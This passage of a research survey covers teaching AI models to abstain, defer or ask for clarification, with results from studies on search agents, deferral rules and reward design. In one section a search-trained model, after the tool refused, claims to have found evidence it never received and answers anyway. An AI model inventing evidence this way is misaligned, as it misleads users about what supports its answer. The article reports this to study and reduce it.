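|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 75% | 91% |

According to the conference summary of *Knowing When to Quit*, the method nearly doubles accuracy on the hardest problems, but this is true only for Phi-3, not Qwen. Abstaining 90% of the time also gives up many correct answers. Out of 100 competition problems, Qwen would get about nine right by answering only ten, compared with 43 by answering them all. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining this often is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points. On GSM8K, where both models started at 87% or 88%, abstaining on a tenth of the problems raised accuracy to 92%.

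On average, the models stopped in the first half of their reasoning. At 10% abstention, this saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as rejecting questions before any reasoning. A network trained on one set of problems also worked well on the other, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. But the main comparison leaves out methods that judge the finished reasoning, so it does not show how much accuracy developers lose by stopping early.

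V also predicts only whether the answer will be right. If the answer has to be supported, the developer would have to train the network on labels for support or run a step checker alongside it. A low V doesn't show whether another search would fix the reasoning.

### Searching until new evidence stops helping

A search agent that lacks a fact can look for it again, but it needs some way to tell when to give up. The system that Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, described in April 2026 keeps a list of what it still needs:

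1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions, and a search engine returns five documents for each.
2. The model turns each document into a short record, which contains a summary, any useful passage, a label (supportive, background or irrelevant) and a confidence in that label.
3. The system adds all the records to a pool, including the irrelevant ones.
4. The model compares the pool with the question. If the evidence is sufficient, it answers.
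5. If not, it lists the missing facts, the conflicts between documents and the search directions that led nowhere. It then writes a new query based on this list, and the system returns to step 1.
6. If gaps remain after the last round, usually the fifth, the model abstains when key parts of the question still lack support, the new documents are mostly irrelevant, and the same directions keep failing.

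Asked where the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy was born, the system might find in the first round that Clara Voss founded it and list her birthplace as missing. The second round might return only pages about the painter of the same name, and the system would record that line of search as useless. If it eventually abstained, it could report that it had identified the founder but not her birthplace.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the method answered 60.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for the best of the other methods. Without the irrelevant records, its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 65.1% to 60.6%. A sixth round made almost no difference, and the share of supportive records in the pool had levelled off by the fourth or fifth round.

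Dong and colleagues report only how well the answers matched the reference answers, so their results are evidence about the search but not about whether the system abstains on the right questions. The design also makes unanswerable questions use the most computation, because the model considers abstaining only after the last round.

### The cost of searching for answers that do not exist

More searching can also make a model less willing to abstain. In January 2026, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared nine models with and without a search tool. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or a detail is missing. With search, the share of answerable questions that the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable ones on which they abstained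 fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper's headline figures, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%, are relative changes.)

Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Average abstention among the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly. For most of these models, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

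The extra cost affected every model. Xie and colleagues measure it as

cost per correct reply = sum of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct replies

An abstention on an unanswerable question counts as a correct reply. Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 rounds of searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven rounds, but it abstained less and less on unanswerable questions and the cost kept rising. For most models, definite answers to unanswerable questions had the highest cost.

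One cause may be what the searches return. People write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows, so even a search on an unanswerable question brings up pages that seem to contain an answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the sorted documents indicated there was no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one. The documents may not fully explain this difference, because famous unsolved problems have many pages that call them unsolved and are also easy to recognise.

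Documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised average abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because they ranked too low in the results. Abstention rose more, to between 60% and 63%, when the instructions told the model that it may abstain, showed it examples, or had it judge first whether the question was answerable. These changes lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points and also reduced the average cost.

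### A search tool that reports a miss

An ordinary search tool returns its best-ranked passages even when none of them is useful, so an agent gets no clear signal that the search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran tested what agents do when the tool returns a refusal instead. They ran each of 557 questions twice, once with a full index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once after deleting the articles that contain the answer. In the second case, the tool replied that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents' instructions did not mention that this could happen.

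The table shows the results for the questions with deleted articles, averaged over the two datasets and rounded. Each pair of figures compares the ordinary tool with the refusing one.

| Agent | Abstained | Answered wrongly | Right from memory, refusing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14%, 94% | 82%, 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31%, 100% | 62%, 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28%, 57% | 50%, 26% | 11% |
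| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2%, 3% | 41%, 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1%, 4% | 51%, 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0%, 1% | 96%, 94% | 5% |

Chandradevan and colleagues call the first three agents compliant. These agents' average rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%, a relative drop of 84%. Haiku complied much less than the two Qwen models, mainly because it abstained on only 34% of the questions from Natural Questions, the simpler dataset.

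Search-R1 is a small model that its developers trained to search. They rewarded only answers that matched the reference, so replying "unknown" never earned a reward. When the search tool refused a request, the model searched more often, then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave when the tool refused, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had found that Polonius is the father of Laertes. This is true in *Hamlet*, but the model had received no document to support it.

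Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Together they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, and they gave no final answer on most of the rest. The 43% figure may be too high, because the scoring program matched text and could miss a right answer that was worded differently. Telling these two models in the system prompt to reply "unknown" without evidence worked better than the refusal, but it still raised their abstention rate to only 17%. A user who needs an answer from the documents can therefore get an unsupported reply even after the tool has reported that it found nothing.

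The wording affected how often the compliant agents abstained, from 79% of the time after an empty list to 84% after the explanation and 93% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A warning of low confidence above the usual passages barely helped, with abstention at 29% compared with 24% for the ordinary tool. Developers who want an agent to stop will therefore do better to withhold poor passages than to label them.

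All these refusals came from a program with exact information about which articles were missing, so the 84% is what a perfect detector would achieve with these three agents. The program never refused on an answerable question, so accuracy on those could not fall. A real tool has to detect a failed search from its results. One detector based on ranking scores refused at least once on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. With it, Qwen3-8B's abstention rose to only 26% in both. A stricter detector, in which a language model judged the passages, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention to 54% and 57%, but it also refused at least once on about three in ten answerable questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only about one point as a result, while Haiku's fell by almost nine points on HotpotQA.

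### When to hand over

If neither more reasoning nor more searching is likely to help, someone else may be able to answer. The usual framework for deciding whether to hand a question over is learning to defer. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) give the basic loss as the model's error if the system keeps the question, or a penalty for using the other party if it hands the question over.

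The earlier comparison between the assistant and the pharmacist becomes a simple rule if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. For the question at hand, let m be the probability that the model is wrong, h the probability that the other party is wrong, and k the cost of asking on the same scale. Answering has an expected loss of m and deferring has an expected loss of h + k, so the system should

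defer if m > h + k

Abstaining has a loss of 1 − r on the same scale, which is 0.2 when L = 4. The system should choose whichever option has the lowest loss.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant can ask a larger model, with k = 0.02, or the pharmacist, with h = 0.02 and k = 0.06 for the delay. With invented error rates for the two models, the expected losses are:

| Case | Answer | Larger model | Pharmacist | Abstain | Best choice |
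|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible weekday line | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Footnote about Saturdays | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Pharmacist |
| Footnote, staff have gone home | 0.40 | 0.17 | none | 0.20 | Larger model |
| Poster over the line, staff have gone home | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.20 | Abstain |

The larger model reads the footnote better than the assistant, but it cannot see what the poster covers. The pharmacist can help in either case because she doesn't need the photo.

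A fixed threshold on the model's own confidence can lead a system to defer the wrong questions. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of error on one question and a person has a 35% chance. On another, the model's chance is 15% and the person's is 2%. Asking the person carries a penalty of 0.05, on a scale where an error counts as 1. A system that defers whenever the model's chance of error is above 20% hands over the first question and keeps the second, although it should do the opposite.

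Because m and h are unknown in practice, learning to defer trains a separate component, the rejector, on questions that both the model and the other party have answered, using their actual errors as the losses. The loss is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever a decision flips, so Rayan and Tewari replace it with a smooth one. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough rejector, minimising the smooth version leads to the same decisions. When the other party is a person, collecting the answers can be expensive.

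### Deferring by length of reasoning

A simpler signal is how long the model has been reasoning, since long chains of thought tend to go with hard questions. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (July 2025), Zellinger and Thomson tested this on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. To defer 10% of the problems, they set a length limit that 10% of the chains exceed. A system could stop the model when it reaches such a limit, before it has produced an answer.

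Deferring 7.5% of questions cut Qwen3 235B-A22B's error rate on the rest from 2.8% to about 1%. Deferring 20% cut DeepSeek R1's error rate from 5.8% to about 3%, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training weakened the link between length and difficulty. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so a developer would need to check whether the link holds for a newer model.

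For Qwen3, the percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 500 questions. Deferring 7.5% means handing over about 38 questions, including roughly nine of those errors. The model would have answered the other 29 correctly, so about three quarters of the expert's work would be unnecessary. Under the deferral rule, handing over these 38 questions is worthwhile only if the expert's error rate on them, plus the cost of asking, is below about 25%.

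The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to whether evidence is missing. Liu and colleagues found that models often reasoned in circles on unanswerable problems, which a length limit would catch. But when models invented answers, their chains of reasoning were usually shorter.

Zellinger and Thomson also put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model to save time. Llama answers if its P(True) score is high, passes the question to the reasoning model if the score is middling, and sends it straight to the expert if the score is low. When Llama handled 60% of the questions itself, the average response time with DeepSeek R1 fell by 37% and the cost by 46%. But accuracy, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91%. With Qwen3 it fell from 99% to 93%, which means about seven times as many errors. The time saved was less than expected because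 the questions that still reached the reasoning model were harder and took it longer.

### Handing over from a chosen point

If the first two steps are sound, it is wasteful to have somebody repeat them. Rayan and Tewari let the model do the beginning of a task and another system do the rest. For each possible hand-over point j, they add the loss from the part that the model has produced to the cost of having the other system finish from there:

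total loss at j = loss of the model's part before j + cost of the rest

The rejector learns to pick the point with the lowest total. Picking the first token means deferring the whole task, and picking a point after the last token means not deferring at all.

In one experiment, a neural network planned the start of a round trip through 50 cities and an exact solver completed it. The researchers measured how much each method shortened the route for a given amount of deferred work. Choosing the point at which to hand over did 11.5% better than deferring at random, and the best all-or-nothing method did 6.2% better than random. When a small language model writing news summaries handed over to a larger one, the gains were 2.4% and 0.4%, but they varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Deferring single tokens and then returning to the small model gave a clearer gain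 of 7.6%.

The token-level rejector is the closer match for a reasoning system because it uses the text written so far as well as the input. The one-time rejector picks its hand-over point from the input alone, before the model has written anything, so it cannot react to a step that fails. A reasoning system could apply the token-level idea at the end of each step. That might be better than offering a hand-over at every token, since Rayan and Tewari got their best one-time results with a smaller choice of points.

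Partial deferral can carry an early mistake into the final answer. The solver had to build on the network's partial route, even if that route was bad. Similarly, if the assistant has misidentified the pharmacy, a person asked only about Saturday hours may give the correct hours for the wrong pharmacy.

### What a person needs to receive

The recipient therefore needs enough information to check the earlier steps and complete the failed one. For the pharmacy door, a useful message to the staff would contain the patient's question, the photo with the Saturday line marked, the name the assistant read over the door, and a note that a poster hides the line. A search agent should add the queries it tried and the passages it found, so that the person doesn't repeat the search. It also helps to include the type of gap, because the person has to judge between conflicting documents but search for a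 missing fact. It is less clear whether to include the model's best guess, which could save time but could also lead the person into the same mistake.

None of the deferral experiments above measured how people perform. Zellinger and Thomson assumed an expert who answers instantly and is always right, and Rayan and Tewari deferred to a solver and a larger model. Zellinger and Thomson do cite research on medical diagnosis by Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) that considers how the strengths of clinicians and models complement each other.

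Labelling studies suggest that people also do worse on the kind of case that a system would hand over to them. Annotators agreed less on subtle cases, such as wrong images of the right kind in the study by Ahmed and colleagues and missing bridges in the StepGap study. Disagreement differs from error, but when two people give opposite verdicts on a case, at least one is wrong.

If people and models find the same questions hard, a person's error rate will be higher on deferred questions than on ordinary ones. Zellinger and Thomson call this possible effect accuracy drag. An expert who is right 98% of the time overall might be right on only 80% of deferred questions. In the pharmacy example, h + k would then be 0.26, and abstaining would be better than asking. Zellinger and Thomson recommend testing candidate experts only on hard questions of the kind the model gets wrong. They also speculate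 that able mathematicians may do worse than a model on routine problems, because they get bored, and better on problems that need imagination.

### Asking the user

Sometimes the best person to defer to is the user. The system asks a clarifying question, the user supplies the missing detail, and the system then answers. Asking is worthwhile if the expected loss after the reply, plus any loss from asking, is lower than the expected loss from the best alternative.

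Suppose that the pharmacy has closed, the poster hides the Saturday line, and the assistant asks for another photo without the poster. With invented figures, the patient manages this 80% of the time, and the assistant then has a 5% chance of error. Otherwise it abstains, with a loss of 0.2. If the request costs the patient 0.03 in trouble, the expected loss is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.11

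This is lower than the 0.20 for abstaining at once. If the patient had already gone home, the chance of getting a new photo would be close to zero and the request would only annoy her.

A clarifying question has no value if every possible reply leads to the same answer. The test by Xie and colleagues includes a question about the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. The right answer depends on which one the user means, but a system could give both capitals instead of asking. Listing every answer is impractical when there are many possibilities, as with a dose that depends on a dog's weight.

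In that test, Xie and colleagues counted a request for clarification as abstention. On questions with a missing detail or an ambiguous meaning, the nine models still abstained only 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. Searching is a poor substitute for asking in such cases, because a search can't find details that only the user knows, such as their dog's weight.

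## Training models to abstain

Thresholds, step checkers and search tools that report when they find nothing all compensate for a model's tendency to answer. Developers can also train the model to abstain, but they first have to change the reward, because the usual one makes models guess.

### Why a score of 1 or 0 teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Suppose a model tries the same question ten times and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and four abstentions. Its average reward is 0.1. Common training methods make a reply more likely if it scores above the average for that question and less likely if it scores below. The right answer is 0.9 above the average, while each wrong answer and each abstention is 0.1 below it. The mean difference from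 the average is therefore (0.9 − 5 × 0.1) / 6, or about +0.07, for the six answers and −0.1 for the abstentions. As a result, training shifts the model from abstaining to answering, even though five of its six answers were wrong.

If each wrong answer loses one point, the average reward falls to (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4. Each abstention is now 0.4 above the average, and the definite answers are on average about 0.27 below it, so training makes abstaining more likely. Any penalty L above 0.2 would also have worked here, because the definite answers are right one time in six and Chow's threshold L / (1 + L) exceeds 1/6 when L exceeds 0.2.

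When a question has no right answer, the usual reward is 0 for every reply, so training on that question doesn't change the model. The model still tries to answer such questions because it learned to do so on other questions, where guesses were sometimes rewarded.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same argument about benchmarks. If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the guesser will have higher accuracy, and a developer who compares models by accuracy will prefer it. The made-up answers start earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could replace those made-up answers with abstentions, but this would lower accuracy because the model would lose its occasional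 lucky guesses.

The version that appeared in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But it attempted almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

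The researchers also tested a safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With ordinary questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, including the penalty for mistakes, and scored the replies by it. The models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty the researchers tried, although at a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

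The experiment shows that a different score would change which method a developer prefers. Kalai and colleagues did not train any model on the new scores, so they do not show how much abstention such training would produce.

### Several failures, one proposed cause

In September 2026, Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, extended the argument to three results that other researchers had reported separately:

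- Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models invent tool calls more often when they have no suitable tool. This happened even when the training consisted only of school mathematics.
- Suleymanov and colleagues had models revise passages that revealed sensitive information. GPT-5 rewrote the passages and kept them useful, while smaller models cut the text by 50% to 73%.
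- Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system which always answers, and answers consistently however someone words the question, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. Such a system can avoid this only by computing when to reply "I don't know".

Ravikumar attributes all three results to the same missing ability and argues that closing the gap requires benchmarks that give credit for abstaining. The first result fits this explanation best, since a reward that never gives credit for declining would produce such a habit. The second concerns refusals for policy reasons, which he acknowledges are different from lacking an answer. He also does not claim that the theorem applies directly to today's language models, because they do not answer consistently in the sense it requires.

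He names conditions that would prove him wrong. His claim about the common cause fails if a single remedy that involves no form of abstention fixes all three of the invented tool calls, the cut text and the loss of abstention that AbstentionBench measured. This condition seems hard to meet, because the last failure is a lack of abstention and almost any remedy for it would count as abstention.

His claim that benchmarks must change has a more useful test. He would withdraw it if training alone, with no change in how benchmarks score models, brought the error rate below 10% on an abstention benchmark that separates out questions the model cannot answer with the information and tools it has. Judge-Then-Solve had already come close in May, with a failure rate of 11.5% for the DeepSeek model. Its training and test questions were similar, so the result does not meet his condition, but it suggests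 that developers can make a lot of progress without waiting for benchmarks to change.

### Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training

A developer can label which training questions can be answered from the evidence and count abstention as the correct response to the rest. This trains the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Alternatively, the developer can give a partial reward for every abstention, which requires no such labels and trains the model to judge how likely it is to answer correctly.

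Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, used labels in September 2026. Their method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, presents the same question with four different contexts. Here is an invented set for the question of which city the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy was born in:

| Context | What it contains | Right reply |
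|---|---|---|
| C0, unsupported | A page about the history of pharmacies in Leeds | Abstain |
| C1, partial | A sentence naming Clara Voss as the founder | Abstain |
| C2, sufficient | The same sentence and one giving Budapest as her birthplace | Budapest |
| C3, redundant | Everything in C2 and a second record of her birth | Budapest |

A model that abstains on every question about obscure people would be right on C0 and C1 but wrong on C2. To get all four right, a model has to detect when the missing fact appears.

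The method compares the model's inclination to answer and to abstain with a score for each context:

s = log P(answer) − log P(abstain)

P(answer) is the probability that the model gives to the first token, or first few tokens, of the right answer, and P(abstain) is the probability of a special abstention token. The score is positive if the right answer is more probable than abstaining. Writing s₀ to s₃ for the four contexts, the training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

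- The reply term is the ordinary loss for predicting the right reply to each context.
- The early term is max(0, s + m) for C0 and C1. It penalises any score above −m, where m is a safety margin.
- The flip term is max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂). It pushes the scores on either side of the switch apart.
- The stability term is max(0, (s₂ − s₃) − d). It penalises a score that drops by more than d when the extra evidence arrives.
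- The recall term is max(0, m − s) on ordinary answerable questions, and it works against over-abstention.

Each term that uses a margin has its own margin. Suppose the flip margin is 1, s₁ is −0.4 and s₂ is 0.3. Both s₁ and s₂ already have the correct signs, but the flip term is still 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. It reaches zero only when s₁ is at most −1 and s₂ is at least 1.

Sato and colleagues built 2,400 sets of four contexts from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on them. For comparison, they trained the same model in three other ways. The token-level method also uses all four contexts, and it relies on the probability of a rejection token while the model writes. The question-level method trains the model to mark each case as sure or unsure before answering. The third method uses only sufficient contexts. Flip accuracy is the share of sets in which the score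 first turns positive at C2.

| Training | Abstained on C0 and C1 | Positive score at C2 | Stable at C3 | Flip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.807 |
| Token-level abstention | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Question-level refusal | 0.904 | 0.570 | 0.456 | 0.412 |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.000 |

Boundary training had the best flip accuracy, 0.807 against 0.781 for the token-level method. The token-level method had a positive score at C2 more often, but its score had turned positive before C2 in about 15% of sets, compared with under 3% for boundary training. However, the score compares abstaining only with the *right* answer. If the model is about to write "Vienna" at C1, the probability of "Budapest" may be so low that the score is negative, and the set can still count as a correct flip.

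A separate test measured how often the models actually gave unsupported answers to held-out questions with insufficient evidence. The rate was 0.095 for boundary training and 0.101 for the token-level method. Boundary training did better on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The rate was 0.778 when training included no contexts with insufficient evidence. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from including such contexts, and the special loss terms added very little at most. With one 3-billion-parameter model and one training run, differences as small as 0.006 could easily be chance.

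The weaker stability matters more for a search agent, which keeps adding documents to its context. The boundary-trained model failed the stability test at C3 in 28% of sets, compared with about 10% for the token-level method. A failure doesn't always mean that the model went back to abstaining, because a large drop in the score counts as a failure even if the score stays positive. The version trained only on sufficient contexts never abstained, yet it failed 34% of the time. Still, an agent that has found the birthplace should not become less sure of it after finding a second record.

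Learning to abstain also reduced the number of right answers. On ordinary answerable questions, the boundary-trained model abstained 23.4% of the time, and its exact-match accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 54.6% for the version that never abstained. The token-level method abstained on 23.6% of these questions.

### A reward for stopping at the gap

Reinforcement-learning rewards can also be based on labels. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, started from the observation that models reason for too long about unanswerable questions. In the chains of thought they examined, models needed at most about a quarter of the text to identify what was missing. In a small experiment, the 83 people whose data they used spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

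Their reward, called SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The chain of thought has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that identifies missing information. If a model identifies the missing information in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then abstains, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If it stops after one more sentence, its reward is about 0.92.

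The training questions came from AbstentionBench and from school mathematics problems with one value removed, and about 60% were unanswerable. Across three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the chains of thought became 44% shorter.

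The shorter reasoning may not have caused the better abstention. A reward for correctness alone, which counted abstention as correct on unanswerable questions, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. The extra term clearly shortens reasoning, and it does so with less harm to accuracy than an ordinary length penalty, which lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points.

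A model could also raise its SURE reward by mentioning the gap later, since a larger k means less waste. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the sentence mentioning the gap stayed in roughly the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Partial credit for a search agent

When a search agent fails on an answerable question, the cause may be a poor query or a weak model, and no label identifies which in advance. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (July 2026) therefore used a partial reward for abstaining in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They changed the reward for the final reply, whereas StepGap adds rewards for separate steps. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns an amount that depends on the question.

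Researchers first tried giving every abstention the same reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any preparation, a reward of just 0.05 made it abstain 99.9% of the time. In principle, a reward of 0.05 should make abstaining better than attempting an answer only if fewer than one attempt in twenty succeeds, but the same model reached 49.3% accuracy with no reward for abstaining.

The training method probably contributed to this. For each question, it divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of the rewards. If four of ten attempts abstain and earn 0.05 each, and the other six fail, training reinforces the abstentions as strongly as if they had earned 1. An agent that has not yet learned to search will meet many such questions, and once it always abstains, it has no successes to learn from.

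Zhang and colleagues instead estimate p, the share of attempts on which an ordinary version of the agent answers the question correctly. The base reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

Here p is the agent's success rate on a question, with values below 0.05 raised to 0.05, and γ is called the courage factor. When γ is 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on the hardest questions and 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time. Before any further adjustment, answering is better when p is above roughly a quarter. A lower γ makes the agent more willing to answer.

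A second part of the formula keeps the overall abstention rate near the rate predicted from the estimates. The reward for abstaining falls when the agent abstains more often than predicted and rises when it abstains less often. Suppose the predicted rate for a batch is 30% and the agent abstains on 65%. The reward for abstaining on one of the hardest questions then drops from 0.45 to about −0.27, which is temporarily worse than the reward for a wrong answer.

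For the main experiment, the model first learned from 5,000 examples of searches by a larger model and then trained on 5,000 multi-hop questions. With γ = 0.2, the average results over three datasets, converted into counts per 1,000 questions, were:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for abstaining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Adjusted reward for abstaining | 529 | 279 | 192 |

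The agent gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. If a right answer earns one point, that trade is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.15 points. The published precision, the share of given answers that were right, rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. About a third of the given answers were still wrong, so a developer would also need a threshold or a step checker.

With the same preparation, a fixed reward no longer caused a collapse, and the adjusted reward had only a modest advantage. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the agent abstained on 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly. With the adjusted reward, it abstained on 22.5% and answered 50.9% correctly. Adding unanswerable questions to the training set, with no special reward, hardly taught the prepared agent to abstain. Even when these made up 30% of the training questions, it abstained only 1.8% of the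 time in the tests.

Models tend to do worse on topics that their training text covers thinly, such as minority cultures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with these estimates of p may therefore abstain more often for people who ask about those topics.

### Keeping rare successes in the training

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from October 2026, addresses the collapse more directly. The reward is 1 for success, c for a fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. A plain training method tries to maximise

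P(success) + c × P(fallback)

Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal from this formula fades as any one outcome becomes nearly certain. If a model abstains 999 times in 1,000, there are almost no attempts for training to reinforce. In a maze game with a safe square as the fallback, an agent trained with the plain method learned to go to that square every time when c was 0.3 or more, but hardly ever went there when c was 0.1.

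Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm makes a success count for more when successes are rare. Suppose ten attempts at a problem produce one success, four abstentions and five errors, and c is 0.4. The plain reward gives the success 1 and each abstention 0.4, a ratio of 2.5. The new method divides its first term among the successes and its second among all replies that are not errors. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the success gets 0.6/1 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 and each abstention gets 0.4/5 = 0.08, a ratio of 8.5.

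This changes the best policy as well as the speed of learning. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed with probability q, and the model can choose how often to attempt it. Under the plain reward, the model should always attempt the problem if q is above c and never if q is below c. Under the new formula, it should still always attempt the problem if q is above c, but if q is below c, it should attempt it with probability (1 − c) / (1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that is a quarter of the time. The extra attempts keep successes in the training data, but a user who asked for caution also gets some guesses.

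The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematical problems. Each prompt ended with one of five instructions, ranging from an instruction to always attempt an answer (c = 0) to one to be careful and not guess (c = 0.8), and the reward depended on the instruction. Kalai and colleagues similarly proposed stating the scoring in the prompt, but here the prompt describes how cautious to be instead of giving a number.

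On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model got 79.1% of problems wrong under the boldest instruction and 8.9% wrong under the most cautious one, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it never abstained under the boldest instruction, it solved about 21% of problems under that instruction and about 18% under the most cautious one. About a third of its cautious answers would then be wrong, although the instruction (c = 0.8) was to answer only when the chance of being right was at least 80%.

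An experiment with the game Minesweeper is closer to reasoning in steps, because each move reveals information and one bad move ends the game. The fallback was to avoid every mine without finishing the board. Training with c = 0.5 raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Without credit for the fallback, the model's errors were concentrated late in the game, when it was running out of turns and only a risky move could still earn a reward. A search agent with few searches left has a similar incentive to guess under an ordinary reward.

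### Judgement or a learned phrase

A trained model might abstain because it has judged the evidence or its own ability, or because certain kinds of question now trigger a stock reply. The question-level method in the study by Sato and colleagues seems to do the latter. It abstained on about 90% of insufficient contexts, but when the missing fact was added, its score was positive only 57% of the time, a weakness that testing only unanswerable questions would have missed.

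The best evidence that abstention carries over beyond the training data comes from GracefulRL, which trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on AbstentionBench, whose questions range from history to medicine. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. Some of the rise may come from the instruction's wording, since a prompt about abstaining also helps models without this training. But the model was trained on solvable problems that were too hard for it and became better at declining questions that nobody could answer, which memorising a list of topics would not explain.

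Its chains of thought give weaker evidence. The model often expresses doubt before it abstains, which Arora and colleagues take as a sign that it recognises its limits. But in two of their examples, one about a hexagon and one about drawing from an urn, it writes almost the same sentence, that it is "not confident in solving this problem at this moment". That sounds like a learned phrase, though it can still be useful, because on AIME it appeared mostly on problems that the model would have got wrong.

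The other methods have had easier tests. Sato and colleagues drew their training and held-out questions from the same three datasets. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained and tested on the same two benchmarks, using a prompt that warned of missing information each time. They caution that the gains may not transfer to other prompts or tasks. Training on images also suggests limited transfer, since teaching models to refuse in general did not stop them from describing absent pictures.

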